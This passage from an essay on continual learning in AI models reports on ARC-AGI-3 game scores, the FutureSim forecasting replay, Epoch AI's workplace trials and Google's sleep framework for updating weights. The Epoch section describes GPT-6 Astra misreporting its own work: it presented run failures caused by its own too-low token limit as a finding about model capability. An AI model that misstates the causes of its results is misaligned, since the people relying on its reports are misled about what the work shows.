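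The single learner of Kalamang is therefore the closest thing to a fair comparison here, but one person is a very small sample. A better study would give people and current models the same unpublished documents, test the people under several time limits, and report both how many requirements each met and how many tasks each solved. It would also report whether the models could run code and whether the people could take notes, since either could change the result more than a new generation of models has.

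## Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

Every CL-bench document contains the rules the model needs. People can also learn without written rules, by trying something and watching what happens. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gave the best-known argument for testing machines on how efficiently they learn rather than on how much they can already do.

For example, skill at chess, like a large vocabulary, is good evidence that a person can learn, but not that a program can. The program's skill may come from knowledge its programmers built in, or from millions of practice games. Chollet says developers can "buy" any level of skill in these two ways.

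His definition of intelligence has four main parts. Skill is how well the learner ends up doing a task. Priors are whatever useful knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the useful information it takes in while learning. The difficulty of generalisation is how far the situations in the test differ from those the learner practised on. Leaving out some weights, the definition averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

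efficiency = skill × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

Suppose somebody donates an old board game to the Harrowick library without its rule sheet. A reader and a computer program each learn it by playing against a machine that accepts only legal moves. Each starts with 20 bits of useful knowledge, such as that one piece can block another. The reader takes in another 30 bits over six games, and the program takes in another 480 bits over ten thousand games. Each then wins 60% of games from new starting positions, which have a difficulty of 0.5.

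reader: 0.6 × 0.5 / (20 + 30) = 0.006

program: 0.6 × 0.5 / (20 + 480) = 0.0006

They play equally well, but the reader learned ten times as efficiently. If the designer had built a winning strategy into the program, the program might have needed no practice, but its efficiency would still have been low because its priors would have been large. If the test had used only positions from the practice games, the difficulty would have been close to zero, and neither learner would have earned much credit.

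These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and no general method can find that length. His tests avoid the problem by using tasks that require very little prior knowledge, so that extra knowledge should give a learner little advantage.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that learning skills efficiently is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough here because the acquisition standard is about learning.

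### From puzzles to games

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. Language models did poorly on it until late 2024, when some began to reason at length. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed leading models at about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 94% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Since the low scores on both tests were temporary, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 may not show a lasting limit either.

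The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the third test on 25 March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. Each game has several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time, by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

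The designers assume players have only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that one thing can be inside another, that things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys and flowers, and they never use green to mean "go".

### Working out the rules of ls20

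The public game ls20 shows what the player has to do. The first level looks like a small maze seen from above. It contains a block, a box with a symbol in it and a small marked tile. A second symbol is in the corner of the screen, near a coloured bar.

A new player presses a key, and the block moves. She presses another, and it moves a different way, so she evidently controls it. The bar gets a little shorter as she goes, which suggests that her moves are limited. She takes the block to the box, but it won't go in.

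She tries the marked tile next. When the block touches it, the symbol in the corner turns. It now looks more like the symbol in the box, so she guesses that the two have to match. She touches the tile again until they do, then returns to the box, and the level ends. If the bar had run out first, she would have lost one of three lives.

ARC Prize says the symbol must go through "various transformations" to reach the goal. Later levels require more kinds of change and longer routes, so she has to reuse what she learned about the tile and the bar while finding out what is new. She has used all four abilities the foundation wants to test: exploring by pressing keys, modelling what the tile does, setting herself the goal of matching the symbols, and planning a route short enough for the bar.

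A player who pressed keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 tries. The designers generally limit random play to one win in 10,000 tries, but they accept the higher rate here because the first level is a tutorial.

### The human players and the scoring rule

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, without explaining the games to them. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

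ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the words "Humans score 100%". This means that some people finished every game, not that a typical person would. Someone who gave up halfway through several games would score well below 100%, because unfinished levels earn nothing.

For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h and a system takes a actions, then

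level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts once and the fifth counts five times. A system that completes the first three levels at the baseline pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40% for the game. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores only 10%.

Counting actions penalises systems that find a solution by trying nearly everything. A person often completes an early level in a few dozen actions. A preview competition in 2025 allowed up to 96,000 actions for a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winning entry, a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen, completed 18 levels.

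### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses for commercial models. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compresses the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it. Neither contains advice about the games.

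| Model | Result published | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at launch | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | at launch | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
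| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores for the models released since October. In the last column, the figures for Fable 5.2 and Carbon are the ones ARC Prize lists, which were most likely obtained with an adapter.

The jump in September surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need much more exploration than a person even when they finished a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, so Astra was more efficient than most of those who succeeded.

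However, the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $340 a game, while the human players cost the foundation about $13 for each game they tried.

### Why the first models failed

The squared scoring rule made the early results look worse than they were. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. In a six-level game, a model that completed only the first two levels, just within the action limit, would score 4% × (1 + 2) / 21, or about 0.6%. Opus 4.6 could therefore have completed a third of the levels and still scored 0.5%, but only the easiest third, because completing many of the later levels would have raised its score further.

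The original baseline was also strict, because it used the second-best of the ten human players. The foundation replaced it in April after finding that luck affected it too much, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The launch scores were still below 1% under the new baseline.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives better evidence that the models were learning badly. It examined 160 recorded games from the two models, which had scored below 0.5%. Often a model correctly identified what one action did but never worked out the general rule. Sometimes it mistook the game for a familiar one, and its prior knowledge made it play worse. Sometimes it completed a level without understanding why, then failed to use the same actions on the next. In ls20, this would mean matching the symbols by accident and then ignoring the tile on the next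 level.

A model might also fail because it can't see the game properly. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by recreating the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. But some of the original puzzles were spatial and didn't translate exactly into text, so the text versions may have been easier to reason about as well as to read.

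Perception probably explains some of the early failures, but nobody has measured how many. The foundation argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, given the same grid. However, the harness also let the model run Python code to analyse its earlier observations, which may have helped it get round a weakness in reading grids. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

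Forgetting explains more of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped older parts of the game. The model was like a player in ls20 who could see that the symbol had turned but couldn't remember why she had touched the tile. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and compressed the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from about 13% to 38%. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

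OpenAI's 38% isn't comparable to Claude Opus 5's 30%, although The Decoder reported that it beat Claude's score. OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the hidden games Claude was tested on.

### How much credit belongs to the software

The adapter added 37 points to Astra's score, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits it with the near-perfect result. But most of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the models themselves, because much the same settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38%, on easier games. Even in the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

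The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because people keep their train of thought from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. In the standard harness, without the adapter, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and it seems to have spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. Astra's notes there were useful and included a shorthand it devised for positions, rules and unfinished plans. But choosing good notes is a different skill from learning a game, and the standard score combines them. The foundation now publishes both scores. Chollet told The Decoder different settings for different companies were acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

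A test that uses purpose-built software is harder to defend as fair, because the software's designers may have done some of the learning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and then plan with it. In July, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's weights, and reached 99% with two Claude models. These scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a different model or setting and kept the better result.

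Schema's method of making and testing hypotheses is general, and the model still has to discover each game's rules. But people chose that method for the model after studying games of this kind. Scores on public games are especially weak evidence. The foundation showed this by releasing software that gets 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

The competition gives better evidence because its games are hidden and the entries must run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. In an earlier round, ARC Prize reported that the team had found that hand-built tools hurt its results, and its gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see images as well as text.

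*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It learns each game only through these files and its context window. However, one of the final submissions used weights already trained with reinforcement learning.

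Astra can also build such tools for itself. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against the game. This is flexible learning by any ordinary standard, though the human players had no computer or even a scratch pad.

### Practice, and what remains after a game

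Even a perfect score measures only part of what Chollet means by intelligence. It accounts for a model's experience inside the game but not its priors, which include far more words than a child ever hears and perhaps many similar games. The foundation believes that leading models learned ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 partly by practising on such puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

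Companies could have generated thousands of similar games after March 2026 and trained their models on them, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, so practice on close copies of the public games would help less than it did with the puzzles. Skill at the puzzles also doesn't automatically transfer to the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Still, if a company trained its model on enough varied games, some of the model's score would come from that training, as Chollet described.

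The games are also more structured than most of what people have to learn. They have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing happens until the player acts. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone, but for these reasons it doesn't claim that the model is AGI. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

What Astra learns in a game stays in its context window and notes, and doesn't change its weights. A person who finished ls20 in March would probably remember in April that the tile turns the symbol, and could go straight to it. Astra would have to start by finding out again what the keys do, unless its software had saved the notes.

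## Learning over days and weeks: a replayed news stream and agents that keep notes

Someone can finish a game like ls20 in one sitting, but most jobs go on for months. In her first three months, the new assistant at the Harrowick library learns which supplier delivers late, which readers prefer a phone call to an email, and how the head librarian likes the monthly report laid out. If a model did her job, its weights would not change in that time, but it could search for information, read a great deal of text at once and keep notes for itself. People disagree about whether that amounts to learning.

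### How an agent uses its notes

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running searches, editing files or sending email. Suppose the library has an agent order its books. In its first week, the agent finds that one supplier takes six weeks to deliver large-print books, not the two weeks listed in the catalogue. Before the session ends, the software prompts the model to record anything worth keeping, and the model adds a line about the delay to a file. When the next session starts, the software puts the file, or a list of its contents, into the context window. The agent then allows for the delay by ordering the summer's large-print books in April.

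The weights are the same as in the first week, so anything the agent has learned on the job has to reach the model through those notes.

This can fail if the model doesn't realise that the delay matters and so never writes it down, or if it records the delay in a file that it doesn't open in April. The model may also write only "this supplier is slow" and then avoid the supplier even for paperbacks, which arrive in two days.

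The same problem arises within a single long session. When the context window is nearly full, the software usually has the model summarise the earlier part of the session and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Any detail the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

### Replaying three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a long stretch of work by replaying the news from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026. The agents had to forecast the answers to 330 questions about events after their models' knowledge cutoffs, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. About half the questions were on international politics or war, and nearly a quarter were on sport.

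An agent started on a simulated 24 December with 7.12 million news articles to search. Each time it chose to move to the next day, the software added that day's articles, about 2,800 on average. The agent decided which questions to work on and when to revise a forecast. After an event happened, the agent saw the right answer and its own score, so it could also learn from its mistakes. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly because research has found that human forecasters who keep updating their beliefs become more accurate.

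The replay works only if agents can't see information from after the date being replayed. In an early run, an agent used Brave, a commercial search engine, to look up the favourites for the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics, limiting the search to pages dated up to 30 January. Brave returned a fan-written page with a January date that listed the medallists from February, because somebody had updated it after the race. The researchers therefore used stored copies of articles that nobody could edit later, and blocked the agents from the live web.

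The researchers kept only about 3% of the questions that language models had drafted from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. They dropped questions that a model could answer confidently from material published before mid-2025, and others that models couldn't answer even with full web access after the event. For 229 of the 330 remaining questions, none of the four best models gave the right answer when run with improved software. A low percentage on FutureSim is therefore no surprise, and it is more useful to look at how a model's score changes as the news comes in.

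### How the scoring punishes overconfidence

An agent can name up to five possible answers to a question and give each a probability. Its score for the question is

score = 1 − (1 − probability of the right answer)² − (sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong answers)

Complete confidence in the right answer scores 1, and complete confidence in a wrong one scores −1. An agent that makes no forecast gets 0. On the project's web page, Goel and colleagues print one of GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal. It gave 34% to Balendra Shah, who did become prime minister, and 18%, 12%, 8% and 5% to four other people. That forecast would score

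1 − 0.66² − 0.18² − 0.12² − 0.08² − 0.05² ≈ 0.51

The formula rewards honesty about uncertainty. Take an agent that names only one answer and gives it probability p, when the real chance that it is right is q. Its average score works out as

q(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p equals q, so the agent does best by stating its real belief. It falls below zero when p is more than twice q. A model with a negative average has therefore been so overconfident that it would have done better to make no forecasts.

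### What the agents learned from the news

GPT-5.5 did best. Its top answer was right for about 25% of the questions by the end, and its average score was positive from the first day. Claude Opus 4.6 started below zero but improved a lot. The other three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, finished below zero with their standard software. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents made forecasts on the first day and then moved through the remaining days without revising them, until the researchers told them to keep updating.

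All five models became more accurate over the three months. This doesn't settle whether they can learn from the news, because forecasts get easier as an event approaches and at least some improvement was to be expected. Further runs with GPT-5.5 give a better idea of how much it gained and how much it missed.

| How GPT-5.5 made its forecasts | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| Over three months, with no new articles arriving | 17.9% |
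| Over three months, with new articles every day | 24.8% |
| Each question separately, the day before its answer came out, with one fixed search | about 16% |
| Each question separately, the day before its answer came out, with as many searches as it liked | 31.2% |

The daily news raised accuracy by about seven points, while starting afresh on each question the day before raised it by thirteen. After following events for three months, the agent had gained only about half as much as the same model could from reading the same articles in a single sitting. A person who had followed Nepal's election since December would normally expect an advantage over someone who started reading the night before.

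This doesn't prove that the agent failed to learn. In the simulation, it had to divide its attention among hundreds of open questions, while in the separate runs it had only one. Goel and colleagues also mention that in the separate runs it had no earlier forecast to hold it back. Both explanations are probably partly right, and separating them would take another experiment, such as one in which an agent follows a single question for three months.

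A second experiment isolates the influence of earlier forecasts. The researchers started every model with the forecasts that Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model, had made on the first day. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved at all. None of them brought its score back to zero, though they could have done so by withdrawing the forecasts on the first day, and they received results showing that they were losing points as questions closed. Two of these models had done much better with their own forecasts.

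This is the paper's most troubling result for anyone who hopes agents will learn on the job, because the feedback was clear and a crude fix was available. But the experiment had no human comparison. People also stick too closely to the first numbers they are given, and a new employee who inherited a colleague's 330 forecasts might leave many of them unchanged.

Even the best model, GPT-5.5, was overconfident. It gave 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least one half. GLM 5.1 was rarely that confident in a wrong answer, but it revised its forecasts least often and so made poor use of the news.

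The only comparison with people comes from Polymarket, a betting website that covered some of the same questions. GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market, including on the winner of the Super Bowl. It moved towards the right answer on Nepal a little later than the bettors did, and it did much worse than the market on the Grammys and a British parliamentary by-election. Roughly matching the market on several questions is impressive, because a market combines the views of many people, who can also read social media, which the agents couldn't. But there were too few of these questions to say which was better overall.

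### Whether the notes helped

Goel and colleagues also built their own software, with more support for notes. It cleared the agent's context window at the end of each simulated day, after warning the agent, which had to go through a note-writing stage before it could move on. The agent kept general lessons, such as a warning about overconfidence, separate from notes on particular questions, such as a list of candidates and the evidence for each. The software also showed the agent how much of its context window it had used and suggested a daily routine.

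With this software, the weaker models' average scores rose above zero. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own uncertainty better than it had with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming. These gains can't all be attributed to the notes, because the software also added the routine and other changes. To test the effect of the notes, the researchers reran three models without the ability to save or read them, and all three did worse. Those agents could still see a file with their latest forecasts and the results of past questions, so the notes must have contributed more than a record of earlier answers.

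In the recorded runs, agents saved the reasons for their forecasts, facts they had found, and lessons from questions that had closed. These notes seem to have helped when a day's search turned up only weak or old evidence. An agent with notes often kept its earlier, sensible estimate, while an agent without them tended to reason the question out again and swing towards a plausible story that the evidence didn't support.

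The notes also did harm. Models sometimes treated a lesson or explanation they had written earlier as an established fact, which led them to make confident mistakes. Suppose the library's agent writes in January, after one slow week, that readers don't want poetry. In March it reads the note, orders no poetry, and sees no poetry borrowed. The assistant might make the same mistake, but she would probably remember that she had based her conclusion on a single week.

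### Newer models

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer frontier models, and a newer model's result on the same questions could be harder to interpret. If the newer model began with strong estimates and failed to improve them as the news came in, it might seem to have known more at the start than these two models but learned less from the news.

But a model that starts well has less room to improve than one that starts badly. It may also have seen some of the news in training, which would leave it less to learn during the replay. Claude Fable 5's training data, for example, ran to January 2026, and 122 of the 330 questions closed that month.

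The problem is worse for later models. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have training data up to June 2026, so all the original questions fall within the period it covers. Testing these models properly requires replaying more recent months with new questions. Goel and colleagues designed the software so that anyone can supply these, and said they would keep updating the questions and articles for new models.

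Forecasting also leaves out part of learning at work, because an agent in FutureSim can't change what happens next. The library's agent, by contrast, could try a different supplier and find out whether the books came sooner.

### Six models at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, experiment planning and research on data centres. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same background material as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

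Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand a task over to a model that scored 100%, but at 65% a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes, and the unmet requirements were often the hard ones.

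In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their limit on output tokens too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

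A second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

Epoch doesn't blame the failures in the October round on the models' inability to learn on the job. Hong and colleagues write that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worse on tasks that needed judgement or required them to pick up a pattern from examples. Picking up a pattern from examples is a kind of learning, but Fable had examples of Epoch's style available while it worked, so a better memory for last month's charts might not have helped much.

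The October design also gave each model only one attempt and no corrections, so it measured how well a model does the job without practice. A new designer whose first chart was too crowded would hear about it from a colleague, and her tenth chart would be better. To find out whether a model could learn the job this way, Epoch would have to correct its work for a few weeks, let it keep notes, and then test it on new tasks.

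One task left the trial because the models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. Nothing suggests that Fable learned this from Epoch. A company may not mind that a model doesn't improve on the job if it is competent from the start, at least for simple work.

### Do notes and long contexts count as learning?

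Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories, call long contexts and search "capability contortions" because they can hide that gap. A model may seem to remember a long project when the software has just fed it the files again. The researchers argue that this workaround is inefficient and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a more practical version of the argument in 2025. He had spent many hours trying to get models to help with jobs such as editing transcripts, and found them decent at the start but impossible to teach as he would a person. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending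 each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, which would never teach anyone to play, however good the advice became.

Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that a long enough context might make a separate method for learning at work unnecessary. One reason to take this seriously is how much a model can now read at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 37 hours to read enough text to fill Claude Fable 5.1's context window, and the model has all of that text available word for word. Models also often use a fact better when it is in the context window than after fine-tuning, as the experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash found.

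A working week is still much less than three months. If a news article averages 500 words, the 2,800 articles that arrived on one day of FutureSim would fill the window about two and a half times. GPT-5.5 used 12.4 million tokens in a single run, so it had to compact its context several times. Nobody reads 2,800 articles a day, so people and agents both have to choose what to read. Larger windows won't remove that need, and on CL-bench, models did much worse with long documents than with short ones.

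The saxophone comparison is unfair to models in some kinds of work. Much of what the library assistant learned in three months would fit on two sheets of paper, including the slow supplier and the readers who want a phone call. An agent with those notes would know these things as reliably as she does, and a second agent could learn them in seconds by reading the same notes. The comparison is fairer for skills that nobody can put fully into words, such as knowing when a chart has too much on it. Fable had the examples and presumably could have recited advice about clean design, but it still made a cluttered chart.

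People rely on notebooks too. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as someone else might believe it from memory. The notebook plays the part of memory in his life because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

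An agent's notes can meet these conditions if its software always loads them. On this view, it would be wrong to score the agent as if it remembered nothing. The FutureSim agents may even have trusted their notes too much. But Otto's notebook replaces memory well because an address is easy to write down, and it would help him less with learning a skill such as drawing.

Unlike Otto, most people who keep a notebook also have a memory of their own. When the assistant reads "check large-print orders", she remembers the reader who waited six weeks for a book, and she may think of that reader when a different supplier is late. The agent that reads the same line has only its notes and the general knowledge it had before it started the job.

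## Writing new knowledge into a trained model: Google's sleep framework

For the library's agent to retain more than what is in its notes, somebody has to change its model's weights. The obvious method, fine-tuning the model every night on that day's events, can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new material. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989.

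### Why a new fact disturbs old ones

A toy model with three weights shows how this happens. All it does is say whether a town's library closes on Wednesdays or Sundays. It has one weight for the word "library" and one for each of two invented towns, Harrowick and Penmoor. It adds the town's weight to the library weight to get a score s, and then computes

p(Wednesdays) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

At the start, the library weight is −2 and both town weights are 0. The score is −2 for either town, so the model gives "Sundays" a probability of 0.88. "Sundays" is the right answer for Penmoor but the wrong one for Harrowick.

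The model is now trained on Harrowick alone. Raising the Harrowick weight would reduce the loss as much as raising the library weight, so training raises both equally. Once each has gone up by 2, the score for Harrowick is 2 and the model gives "Wednesdays" a probability of 0.88. But the library weight is now 0, so the score for Penmoor is also 0, and the probability of "Sundays" for Penmoor has dropped from 0.88 to 0.5, even though Penmoor wasn't in this training.

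The model could have stored both facts. With a library weight of −2 and a Harrowick weight of 4, it would give the right answer for each town a probability of 0.88. Training on a mixture of examples from the two towns would lead to weights that work for both, because the Penmoor examples would push the library weight back down whenever it rose too far. Pretraining mixes text on every subject in this way, while a nightly update trains the model only on the day's events.

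The same thing happens across the billions of weights in a real model. For a small update of size η, the loss on an old fact changes by about

−η × (g_old · g_new)

where each g lists how fast the loss on that fact rises as each weight rises. If the product of the two lists is negative, an update that helps with the new fact makes the old one worse.

Each way of protecting a model's existing knowledge during further training has a drawback. Smaller updates do less damage but teach the model less. Mixing in old text repairs the damage but means repeating some of the original training. Keeping the old weights fixed and adding new ones protects that knowledge but makes the model larger.

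The brain may avoid the problem by having two learning systems. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and can fit them in among older memories. Some of the replay happens during sleep.

### Waking, consolidation and dreaming

In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues applied this idea to language models. An early version became public in September 2025 and the current one in June 2026. Google Research published a shorter account, *The sleep framework*, on 27 October.

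In an ordinary language model, attention processes the text of the current conversation, while the layers that hold most of the knowledge from training stay fixed after release. Behrouz and colleagues use Hope, a design from the continual learning work that Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) described in *Introducing Nested Learning*. Hope has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. In one example, the fastest updates every 1,000 tokens, the next every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000.

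While the model is awake, it reads and answers as usual, and its fast blocks change based on what it reads. If the library's agent learns about the slow supplier, a fast block can store this information, but the block's next update may overwrite it.

The model therefore goes to sleep just before a fast block is due for an update, and takes in no new text while asleep. The software calculates the block's new weights without applying them yet, and adds a small set of fresh weights to the next, slower block. The teacher is the model as it was before these changes, which still holds the fact about the supplier. The student is a version with the updated fast block and the fresh weights. The teacher generates passages, and training adjusts the fresh weights until the student gives nearly the same probabilities as the teacher. Training one model to match another's output is called distillation.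 Afterwards the software applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

All the student's other weights stay fixed during distillation. In the toy model, this would be like giving Harrowick its own new weight and leaving the library weight at −2.

Behrouz and colleagues found that a student model could hold the knowledge after distillation and still not use it well. So they added reinforcement learning, in which the student completes passages that the teacher wrote and receives a reward for matching their meaning and wording.

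The model can't grow forever. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including spare weights from the start and switching them on a few at a time, but they don't test what happens when these run out.

In the next stage, dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. Choosing components at random mixes in unrelated knowledge, which is meant to help the model find connections. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each kept text and rewards the model for the texts that made a copy better at the task.

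The paper describes dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision. No human supervises the writing, but the reward depends on some way to measure whether a copy has improved. In an experiment, that can be a set of questions with known answers, which nobody writes for a day's work at the library.

### Absorbing facts and learning two languages

Behrouz and colleagues tested how well the model absorbs facts by training it on passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia extracts with questions, and then asking it the questions without the passages.

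| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages taught the model almost nothing it could use in an answer, much like training on a single biography of Anya Briar Forger. Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which gives the model the same facts in other words. The sleep framework beats SEAL, in which the model also writes its own practice texts, by only two or three points.

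Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, although it had trained on the passages that contain the answers. The experiment is also a weak test of forgetting, because the model trained on all 200 passages in a single run instead of one after another.

The translation experiment does test forgetting. The models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, the language from the grammar-book test, into English. Models that learned the languages one after the other using only their context lost most of what they had gained. Versions of Hope with more stages of consolidation kept more, and the version with three stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than plain in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

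This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the sequence has only two languages, and Behrouz and colleagues plot the scores without giving the numbers. Hope also did best when models had to learn new categories over time, such as 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask.

Some of the other results are less impressive than they first appear. On a few-shot version of Chollet's grid puzzles, the sleep framework scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. But the researchers filtered out puzzles that were too hard, then tested only eight, with five dreams for each. So 32 of 40 dreams led to a right answer, against 29 for SEAL. Hope also kept finding facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens when it was fine-tuned on the benchmark, but its score fell substantially without fine-tuning.

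The models in these experiments were small, with about 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Qwen3.8-2.4T, one of the models in the CL-bench comparison, is 300 times the size of the largest. Leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models. A larger model might forget less because it has more room, but fine-tuning a copy of it for every dream would take far more computation. In the paper, ordinary fine-tuning was four times as efficient as the sleep framework over the same number of training steps, but ordinary fine-tuning took about four times as long to reach the same scores on competition mathematics.

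### One passage after another

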